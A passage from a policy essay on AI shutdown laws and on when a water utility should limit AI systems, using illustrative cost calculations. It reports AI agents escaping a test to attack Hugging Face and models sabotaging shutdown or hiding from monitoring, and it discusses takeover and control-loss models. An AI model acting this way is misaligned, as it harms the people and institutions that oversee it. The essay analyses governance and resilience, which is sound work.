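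Participants also thought the government would need help from the companies that build and run the equipment, some of them abroad. Some participants suggested building switches physically into machines, in case a compromised machine ignored a command. Two groups worried about how putting switches into so many connected products would affect security and civil rights. Every group expected its emergency measures to cause social and economic damage and wanted estimates of that damage, but nobody could provide them.

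Participants wanted to confront China if it had attacked, but wanted its help to contain the agents if they were acting alone. They therefore looked for steps that would be useful in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. In the second half of the exercise, all the groups wanted backups to restore services such as finance, food and health care.

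The exercise is useful mainly as a record of what experienced people asked for and could not have: a list of what to disconnect, a way to disconnect only part of it, and something to run in its place. A two-hour exercise cannot show whether a shutdown would work, and this one began after the agents had spread, which makes preparation look more useful than anything the government could do on the day.

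### Who could order a shutdown

Lawmakers have proposed several ways to give governments or developers a switch. The table includes existing law and a voluntary agreement for comparison.

| Measure | Who could order what | Latest documented step |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | The homeland security secretary could order a developer to limit, suspend or shut down a model | In a House committee on 26 November 2026 |
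| AI Emergency Button Act (US) | Developers would have to build a switch, and would decide when to use it | A senator blocked fast passage on 16 September 2026 |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (US) | It would create standards for monitoring and shutting down agents, with no known power to order a shutdown | Before the House by 21 September 2026 |
| MPs' amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK) | A minister could shut down AI systems or data centres | The government had rejected the idea by 11 September 2026 |
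| AI Act (EU) | Operators must suspend a dangerous high-risk system, and national authorities can order its withdrawal | In force, but the duties for high-risk infrastructure systems start on 2 December 2027 |
| White House accord (US) | Nobody could order anything | Six companies signed it on 29 September 2026 |

The AI Kill Switch Act is the most detailed of the American bills. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026. It would cover models that took more than $100m of computing to train and earned their operators at least $500m in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Developers would have 15 days to report an incident. Fines would reach $2m a day, or $20m a day for defying an emergency order.

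The secretary could act if a model sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from monitoring, or ignored instructions while working in critical infrastructure. The secretary could also act if a model's unintended behaviour caused at least 10 deaths or $100m of damage. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that an order would have to be proportionate, so the secretary might first tell the developer to disable one capability or restrict some users. The developer would carry out the order itself and might have to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model.

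Some cases could fall outside the bill. A new model has no revenue from the previous year, so coverage might depend on whether it counts as the same technology as its predecessor. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that developers offer to others. It therefore might not have covered the incident that prompted it, in which OpenAI's agents, using an unreleased model, escaped a test in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

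Lieu wants a vote on the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise he will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. Giella (2026) recalls in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that President Trump said before the election he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. But AI safety is one of the few subjects with support in both parties.

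Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the decision to the companies. Kennedy tried to advance it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul objected, so the Senate has not voted on the bill's merits. Paul asked whether doctors would need a kill switch in software that analyses prescriptions (News, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026).

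The Stop Rogue AI Act bears most directly on a utility's daily work. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop guidelines for tracking agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) reports that the standards would apply to agents inside government and corporate networks and would include ways to shut them down. WLRN also describes the FRONTIER Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Suspending development would not by itself remove a model that the water utility was already using.

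In May, the British MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment that went further than the American bills in one respect, by letting the minister shut down whole data centres. Operators would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises, and could have challenged an order in the High Court (Computer Weekly, *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*). The government rejected the idea of a kill switch in September, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). That argument is a good reason to doubt that Britain could contain a model, but a weaker reason to leave an AI system connected to a British water utility.

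On 19 October the government put forward its own amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help officials understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent more of them, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. Inspection could help a minister decide whether a system is dangerous, but shutting it down is a different power.

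The EU's AI Act relies more on operators. People who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it and bring it to a safe stop. An operator with reason to think the system poses a serious risk must suspend it and inform the supplier and the national authority. The authority can order the supplier to correct or withdraw the system. The EU has postponed these duties for infrastructure systems until 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then, they might not apply to the water utility's scheduler, because the Act covers safety components and a system that mainly saves electricity may not be one.

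The White House accord commits Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). An operator therefore cannot rely on it to get a dangerous model withdrawn or to keep a safe one available.

### When the switch is the danger

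Shutting down a model could cause the kind of disaster the shutdown is meant to prevent. If 400 utilities schedule their pumps with the same model, an order to suspend it stops the scheduler at all of them at once. The official who gives the order may have misread the evidence, or an attacker may have made the model look dangerous to provoke a shutdown. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) describes how one attack on the AI supply chain could spread through several industries, and the effects of a shutdown could spread through the same connections.

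Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, doubts that the government could use the AI Kill Switch Act quickly enough to stop an intrusion. He told Reason that the power is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" or to create unforeseen problems (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). He also fears that companies would do only the legal minimum on safety, when they might otherwise have competed on it.

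Tested fallbacks and partial shutdowns reduce the danger. Suppose each of the 400 utilities has a fallback that works 60% of the time. A full shutdown would leave 160 in difficulty (400 × 0.4). If rehearsals raise the success rate to 95%, the number falls to 20. If the order also stops only systems that can send commands to pumps, and a quarter of the utilities let their systems do this, the number falls to five (100 × 0.05).

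The arithmetic gives the average number of failures, but the worst case could still be bad if the fallbacks share a weakness. For example, all 400 utilities might switch to the same earlier version of the model and find that it has the same fault. Regulators could ask utilities for their maps and compare them to look for shared weaknesses, but the combined map would be valuable to an attacker and would need protection.

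The US government can already take a widely used model out of service, so rejecting the AI Kill Switch Act would not remove the danger either. It did this in June with export controls, without notice or gradual steps. The Act would require a proportionate response and, where possible, a warning to affected users. But it would add a new power without removing the old one, and officials may use a power more readily once a law sets out how.

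The bill also places its duties on developers. A developer can offer an earlier model, but it can't add an engineer to a utility's night shift. It may not know that the utility uses its model to schedule pumps, because the utility bought the system from another company. The utility might not learn of an order until the next day's schedule failed to arrive.

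## Deciding whether to act now or wait

The water utility could pay for its manual fallback and one-way data link this year, or wait until the AI system gives it a reason to act. A window of influence is a period when people can set boundaries before the cost of doing so becomes much higher or prohibitive. If the utility is in such a window, waiting will cost it more. If it isn't, by acting now it may spend money on limits that it never needs or that don't suit the AI it ends up with.

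### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that nobody can predict a technology's social consequences early in its life, and that by the time people discover the bad ones, the technology is often so much a part of the economy and society that it is extremely difficult to control (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). He summarized the problem by saying that "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", but once the need is apparent, change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012).

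*Collingridge and Educational Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out Collingridge's reasoning as a formal argument, which Collingridge never did himself. A technology is either at an early stage, when people don't know what to change, or at a late stage, when changing it is slow and expensive. Either way, it is hard to control. The formal version makes it easier to see that the argument is weak because it allows for only two stages. The water utility might have a useful middle stage in its second year, when the engineer has seen several hundred of the system's schedules but the repair crews have not yet arranged their work around them.

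*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains why the middle stage may be short. It attributes the difficulty of late control to the groups that form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it. At the utility, these would include the supplier, the manager who argued for the system and the crews who like the new rota. These groups start to form as soon as the system is useful, which is also when the engineer starts to learn what is wrong with it.

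### How a small lead becomes permanent

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1989) showed one way a choice becomes hard to reverse. Random events can lock an economy into a technology that may not be the best available. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), begins with an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. The more people drive on one side, the better it is to join them. Once one side gets far enough ahead, perhaps because a dog ran into the road, everyone ends up on it, and a small payment to individual drivers will not persuade them to switch.

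Arthur's model has two technologies and two kinds of buyer, who arrive one at a time in random order. Each kind naturally prefers a different technology. But every purchase of a technology makes it more valuable to the next buyer, because users' experience goes into better versions of it. Economists call this increasing returns.

Suppose water utilities can choose between an AI system that commands the pumps directly and one that only recommends schedules. Half of them prefer direct command by 10 points, and the other half prefer recommendations by 10 points. Each sale adds 2 points to the value of that kind of system for every later buyer. (All these figures are invented.) If direct-command systems get six sales ahead, they gain a 12-point advantage, which is enough to make even the utilities that prefer recommendations buy them. From then on, every utility buys a direct-command system,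 so the lead can only grow.

Until one kind gets six sales ahead, each new buyer is equally likely to choose either. It takes 36 sales on average for one kind to win, and each has an equal chance. If a regulator gives buyers of the recommending kind a 4-point subsidy from the start, direct command needs a lead of eight to win and the recommending kind needs only four, so direct command's chance falls from 50% to 33%. If the regulator waits until direct command has won and made another 100 sales, direct command is 106 sales ahead and worth 202 points more (2 × 106 − 10) even to utilities that would have preferred the alternative, so the same subsidy has no effect.

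There is at least one plausible case of lock-in to an inferior technology in energy infrastructure. Cowan (1990) traces the dominance of light-water nuclear reactors largely to the US Navy, which adopted and developed them early for submarines. By the time other reactor types were ready for the civilian market, light water was entrenched, although experts considered it inferior. In simulations from *Backing the Wrong Horse*, a thesis on the same subject, stronger learning effects brought lock-in sooner and made the inferior technology more likely to win. This is a concern for AI systems if a supplier can pass what it learns at one utility to all the others in the next update.

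Arthur's 1983 model leaves out some things that matter for AI. Nobody in the model owns the technologies or sets their prices, whereas an AI supplier can sell at a loss to get ahead early. Its buyers also ignore what later buyers might do, and Arthur found that lock-in can get worse when they take this into account. Other differences make lock-in less likely. If sales stop improving a product after a while, competing products may both survive. Historians also dispute whether chance decided some of the famous cases, such as the victory of petrol cars over steam and electric ones. The most important difference for the utility is that a product built to command pumps can usually also print a schedule, so a utility locked into the product may still be free to refuse it write access, at least while the supplier supports that arrangement.

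### The date when it is too late

The point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer change the outcome, even if they still appear to be in charge. Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that people who want to reduce the risk from AI should plan around this moment. It could come years before any AI system visibly takes power.

He gives three examples. In the first, a developer has a superhuman AI that is still contained, but nobody knows how to make it safe and competitors will soon release their own. In the second, AI tools for persuasion have damaged public debate so badly that governments cannot take the risk seriously. The third is the closest to infrastructure. Weak and narrow AI systems are spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition blocks attempts to slow them down or keep them out of positions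 of power. People then wish they had built a political movement earlier, when there was less opposition.

Kokotajlo offers no evidence that any of these possibilities has happened. He also accepts that influence might be lost gradually over several years, and that this may have already begun. This makes his argument difficult to test, because someone who thinks the point of no return is ten years away and someone who thinks it has passed would both see the water utility's pumps working normally today.

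The loss of control is easier to date at a single utility. If the last engineer who can run the pumps by hand retires in March and the AI system fails in November, the utility lost its fallback in March. The retirement date is in a personnel file, but the loss triggered no alarm. This is a poor example of a point of no return, though, because the utility could usually recover the skill within a year or so, unless nobody would accept the drawbacks of going back, as MIRI's essay predicts.

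### Amodei's call for more time

The most prominent recent call to act soon came from Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked developers in September to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He said he had changed his mind because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, as it helped to build its own successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with equally bad goals could take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

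Amodei thinks that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, provided developers used it to make models safer. His plan has three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calls a pause in training "infeasible and undesirable" but proposes a law with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

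In 2023 an open letter asked AI developers to pause their largest experiments. Amodei says this made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so there was little to study. He compares it to learning about human psychology from bacteria. Current models do fail in ways that researchers can investigate. So on his account, people can act too early as well as too late, and those who act too early waste the time. A sceptic could reply that in 2029 people may also say there was little to study in the models of 2026.

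The figure of 6 to 12 months reflects a worry, not a calculation. Fortune (2026) observed in January that Amodei had been largely accurate about when certain AI capabilities would arrive, but not always about their effects. He also has a commercial interest in his plan, which would let developers slow down without losing ground to one another. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing as one of several readings of the essay, though he prefers to take its worries at face value. Other critics think the plan asks for too little. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's own safety standards woefully inadequate.

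A water utility can't slow frontier AI development, and it should not count on anyone else doing so. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the reaction from China was hostile. Amodei concedes that laws take time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* had illustrated the gap between the speed of political institutions and that of AI by comparing the institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

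### The case for waiting

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor think there is much more time. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They distinguish the invention of new AI methods from the products companies build with them, and both from the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. Electric motors took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity figures, because factories had to be laid out differently before the motors made them more productive.

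Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They also describe a sepsis warning tool for hospitals from the software company Epic. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. Failures like this give hospitals and their regulators good reason to go slowly.

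Their argument is meant to hold even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, so it is also a reply to Amodei's point about AI building its successors. A better model doesn't shorten the time a utility needs to test it and retrain its staff. This is consistent with the lack of any documented case of a general-purpose model directly controlling pumps or breakers. Amodei partly agrees. Fortune reports that he expected AI to match humans within two years but to displace only half of entry-level knowledge workers within five, because the technology takes time to spread.

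However, some of their evidence is getting old. They cite a study from August 2024 in which 40% of US adults had used generative AI but used it for at most 3.5% of working hours. Slow adoption also protects a utility only from its own AI, not from outside agents like the one that got into Australia's Medicare portal.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry that early rules can "prematurely freeze" products and ways of working. A rule might label a whole field as high-risk even though tasks within a field differ more than fields differ from each other. Another might distinguish only between fully automated decisions and those that aren't, which would discourage companies from trying new kinds of oversight in between.

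The water utility could make this mistake too. A rule that the engineer must type in every schedule by hand suits the utility's current system. In three years an independent checking program might catch more bad schedules than a tired engineer does, but by then the auditors will have built their inspections around manual entry, and the supplier will have designed its screens for it. Arthur's model also applies here, since each organisation that adapts to a rule makes it harder to replace.

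Waiting to restrict AI also lets people enjoy its benefits sooner. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and says his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can reliably quantify the benefits that would be lost to restrictions. This is easier at a water utility, where the finance department can estimate the savings on electricity and labour.

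Their preferred policy is resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from unpredictable failures. They support measures that help however AI turns out, such as early-warning systems and mandatory reports of failures. They also want control at the lowest practical level, with the organisations and people who use AI, which is the level at which a utility sets its own boundaries. Regulation can speed up adoption, as it did after 2016, when clear US rules for small drones led to a rapid rise in registrations. Late rules sometimes work too, and regulators introduced new curbs on trading after the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading probably played a part. But waiting is riskier for critical infrastructure, because a week without water does a city more lasting harm than a brief crash does to markets.

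In later work, Narayanan and Kapoor still expect a long timescale and put more weight on preparation. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stressed that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. In a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected the effects to take "decades, not months or years". In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that institutions need serious reform to cope with advanced AI, and called resilience the most neglected part of the response. Their list of essays, *At a glance*, includes one from July 2026 by Narayanan and Akash Kapur on the risk that businesses become locked in to AI suppliers. So the best-known advocates of patience, who object to drastic national measures based on fear of superintelligence, would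 probably not object to a one-way data link.

### Earlier warnings and separate windows

People have wrongly predicted imminent change before. Mounk recalls that in 2017 somebody now very famous in Silicon Valley pointed at a green field and said robots would be building skyscrapers there in 18 months. Nine years later, California still had a housing crisis. A utility manager who has heard a few such predictions may start to ignore them.

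A warning deserves less attention if the same people often warn when nothing is about to happen. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 20% chance that her window will close within three years. If experts warn in 80% of cases where a window is about to close and in 40% of cases where it isn't, a warning should raise her estimate to 33% (0.16 ÷ 0.48). If they warn equally often in both cases, her estimate should stay at 20%. A long record of false alarms is therefore a reason to ignore the warnings, but it doesn't show that the window will stay open. Some warnings also look mistaken because people acted on them in time.

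The manager could get better dates from her own contracts. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to affect sectors at different speeds, and the speed also varies within a single utility. The utility may have only until next year to act on customer service, before an AI agent handles most complaints and the call centre has shrunk. Its pumps, meanwhile, have no connection to any AI system. If the utility is due to replace its pump controllers in 2028, specifying a physical limit will be cheapest when it writes the order. Pendleton and colleagues at Carnegie call their remedies time-sensitive, but the deadline will differ for each remedy and each operator.

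The Pentagon's removal of Claude supports both sides, because it took seven months but did eventually succeed, if the Pentagon's own account is right.

### Time to learn and time left

Waiting makes sense only if people learn something in the meantime and can still act on it. *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, by the research group EleutherAI, models this problem for AI as a whole. In the model, people and cooperative AI systems do useful work and develop tools for monitoring AI, but they also accidentally produce some AI that works against them, which EleutherAI calls leakage. This uncooperative AI produces more uncooperative AI and gets better at hiding. People can fix only the misbehaviour that their monitoring detects.

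Under EleutherAI's best guesses for today's conditions, about 25% of all AI labour eventually becomes uncooperative, and small changes to those inputs lead to a full takeover. The group says several important inputs are very uncertain, including how effectively uncooperative behaviour spreads. This sensitivity makes the result a weak forecast, but it shows which measurements would be worth making.

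EleutherAI also proposes estimating how long the important lessons take to learn, so that people don't lose control before they can see a problem. Its planned early-warning work would also account for the delay before anyone responds. An operator can safely wait if the time to learn plus the time to respond is shorter than the time left before control is lost.

Suppose the engineer needs 12 months of records to judge whether the AI system should keep its two-way connection. Replacing that connection with a one-way link would take another 8 months, including approval, but the supplier will stop supporting one-way links in 18 months. The utility would finish two months too late (12 + 8 − 18), although either step alone would fit. The extra year Amodei wants could help an operator in this position. If slower progress at the frontier delayed the supplier's change by a year, the utility would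 finish with ten months to spare.

Rare failures take much longer to learn about. If an AI system has a 4% chance of causing an outage each year, a single utility would wait 25 years on average to see one. Forty utilities sharing their records would have an 80% chance of seeing at least one within a year (1 − 0.96⁴⁰). A utility that is waiting for evidence should therefore know who is collecting it.

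Old records can also shorten the wait. EleutherAI recommends retesting old models with new auditing tools. If each new tool finds more misbehaviour in the same model, the earlier audits were missing a lot, and if the results level off, the auditors have probably found nearly all of it. The utility could do the same with 500 old pump schedules, but only if it keeps them and a record of the data behind them. Say its first check finds 6 bad schedules, a better check a year later finds 11, and the next finds 12. The first check missed almost half of those 11, and the small rise to 12 suggests that few remain, unless all three checks miss the same kinds of problem.

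### What acting early is worth

The utility can combine the main arguments in one calculation. Suppose, again using invented figures, that a one-way link costs $1m to install now and $4m in three years, when more equipment will rely on the two-way connection. Let *q* be the chance that the utility will need the link. A utility that waits pays only if it needs the link, so waiting costs $4m × *q* on average. Acting now is cheaper if *q* is above 25% (1 ÷ 4).

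That assumes the utility can always install the link later. There may instead be a 20% chance that it can't, and going without a link it needs might cost $50m. In that case, if the utility turns out to need the link, the average cost of having waited rises to $13.2m (0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 50). Acting now then pays if *q* is above 7.6% (1 ÷ 13.2).

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about bad early rules raises the threshold again. If a $1m link installed today has a 50% chance of being useless against the problem that eventually appears, it saves an average of only $6.6m when the need arises, instead of $13.2m. The threshold then doubles to 15.2%. A manager who estimates *q* at 10% would wait under the first set of assumptions, act under the second and wait again under the third.

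The table starts from the 15.2% threshold and changes one assumption at a time. A low threshold favours acting now.

| Assumption | Value above | If it favours acting | Threshold | If it favours waiting | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the utility cannot install the link later | 20% | 40% | 8.9% | 2% | 40.7% |
| Chance that an early link proves useless | 50% | 20% | 9.5% | 80% | 37.9% |
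| Loss if the utility needs a link and cannot have one | $50m | $200m | 4.6% | $10m | 38.5% |
| Price of installing it later | $4m | $8m | 12.2% | $1.5m | 17.9% |
| Savings given up by acting early | None | None | 15.2% | $1m | 30.3% |

The burden of acting later, which Collingridge emphasised, matters least in this example. Doubling it lowers the threshold by only three percentage points. The chance that the window closes altogether matters far more, and Kokotajlo and Arthur give reasons to worry about it. Narayanan and Kapoor think sudden closure is unlikely and that early rules often fit badly, so their estimates of both chances would favour waiting. Amodei's claim that safety work made little sense in 2023 but makes sense now is about the second row. Two people could therefore agree on how dangerous AI is and still disagree about when to act.

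None of these probabilities comes from data. Narayanan and Kapoor object to estimates of AI risk in general because there is no set of similar past events to draw on, and experts' figures can differ by orders of magnitude. The utility's figures are easier to check than most, since an installer can quote a price for the link and the supplier can say how long it will support one. But the chance that today's link will suit the AI systems of 2029 is closer to guesswork. The calculation also leaves out any harm during the three years of waiting, which would favour acting now.

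Suppose the utility can also take a smaller step now, spending $0.2m to reserve space for a link in its control cabinets and get a contract term that obliges the supplier to support one. This lowers the chance of being unable to install the link later from 20% to 5%. If the need arises, having waited would then cost $6.3m on average (0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 50) instead of $13.2m, so the reservation is worth buying if *q* is above 2.9% (0.2 ÷ 6.9). Installing the link now as well is worthwhile only if *q* is above about 32% (1 ÷ 3.15), because an early link would still be useless half the time.

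A manager who thinks *q* is 10% and a colleague who thinks it is 30% would both buy the reservation, so they don't have to settle their argument about AI before the next budget. They still need to agree on when to review the decision and what would change their minds. For example, they could agree to install the link if the supplier announces that it will end support, or if the engineer finds a third bad schedule in a year.
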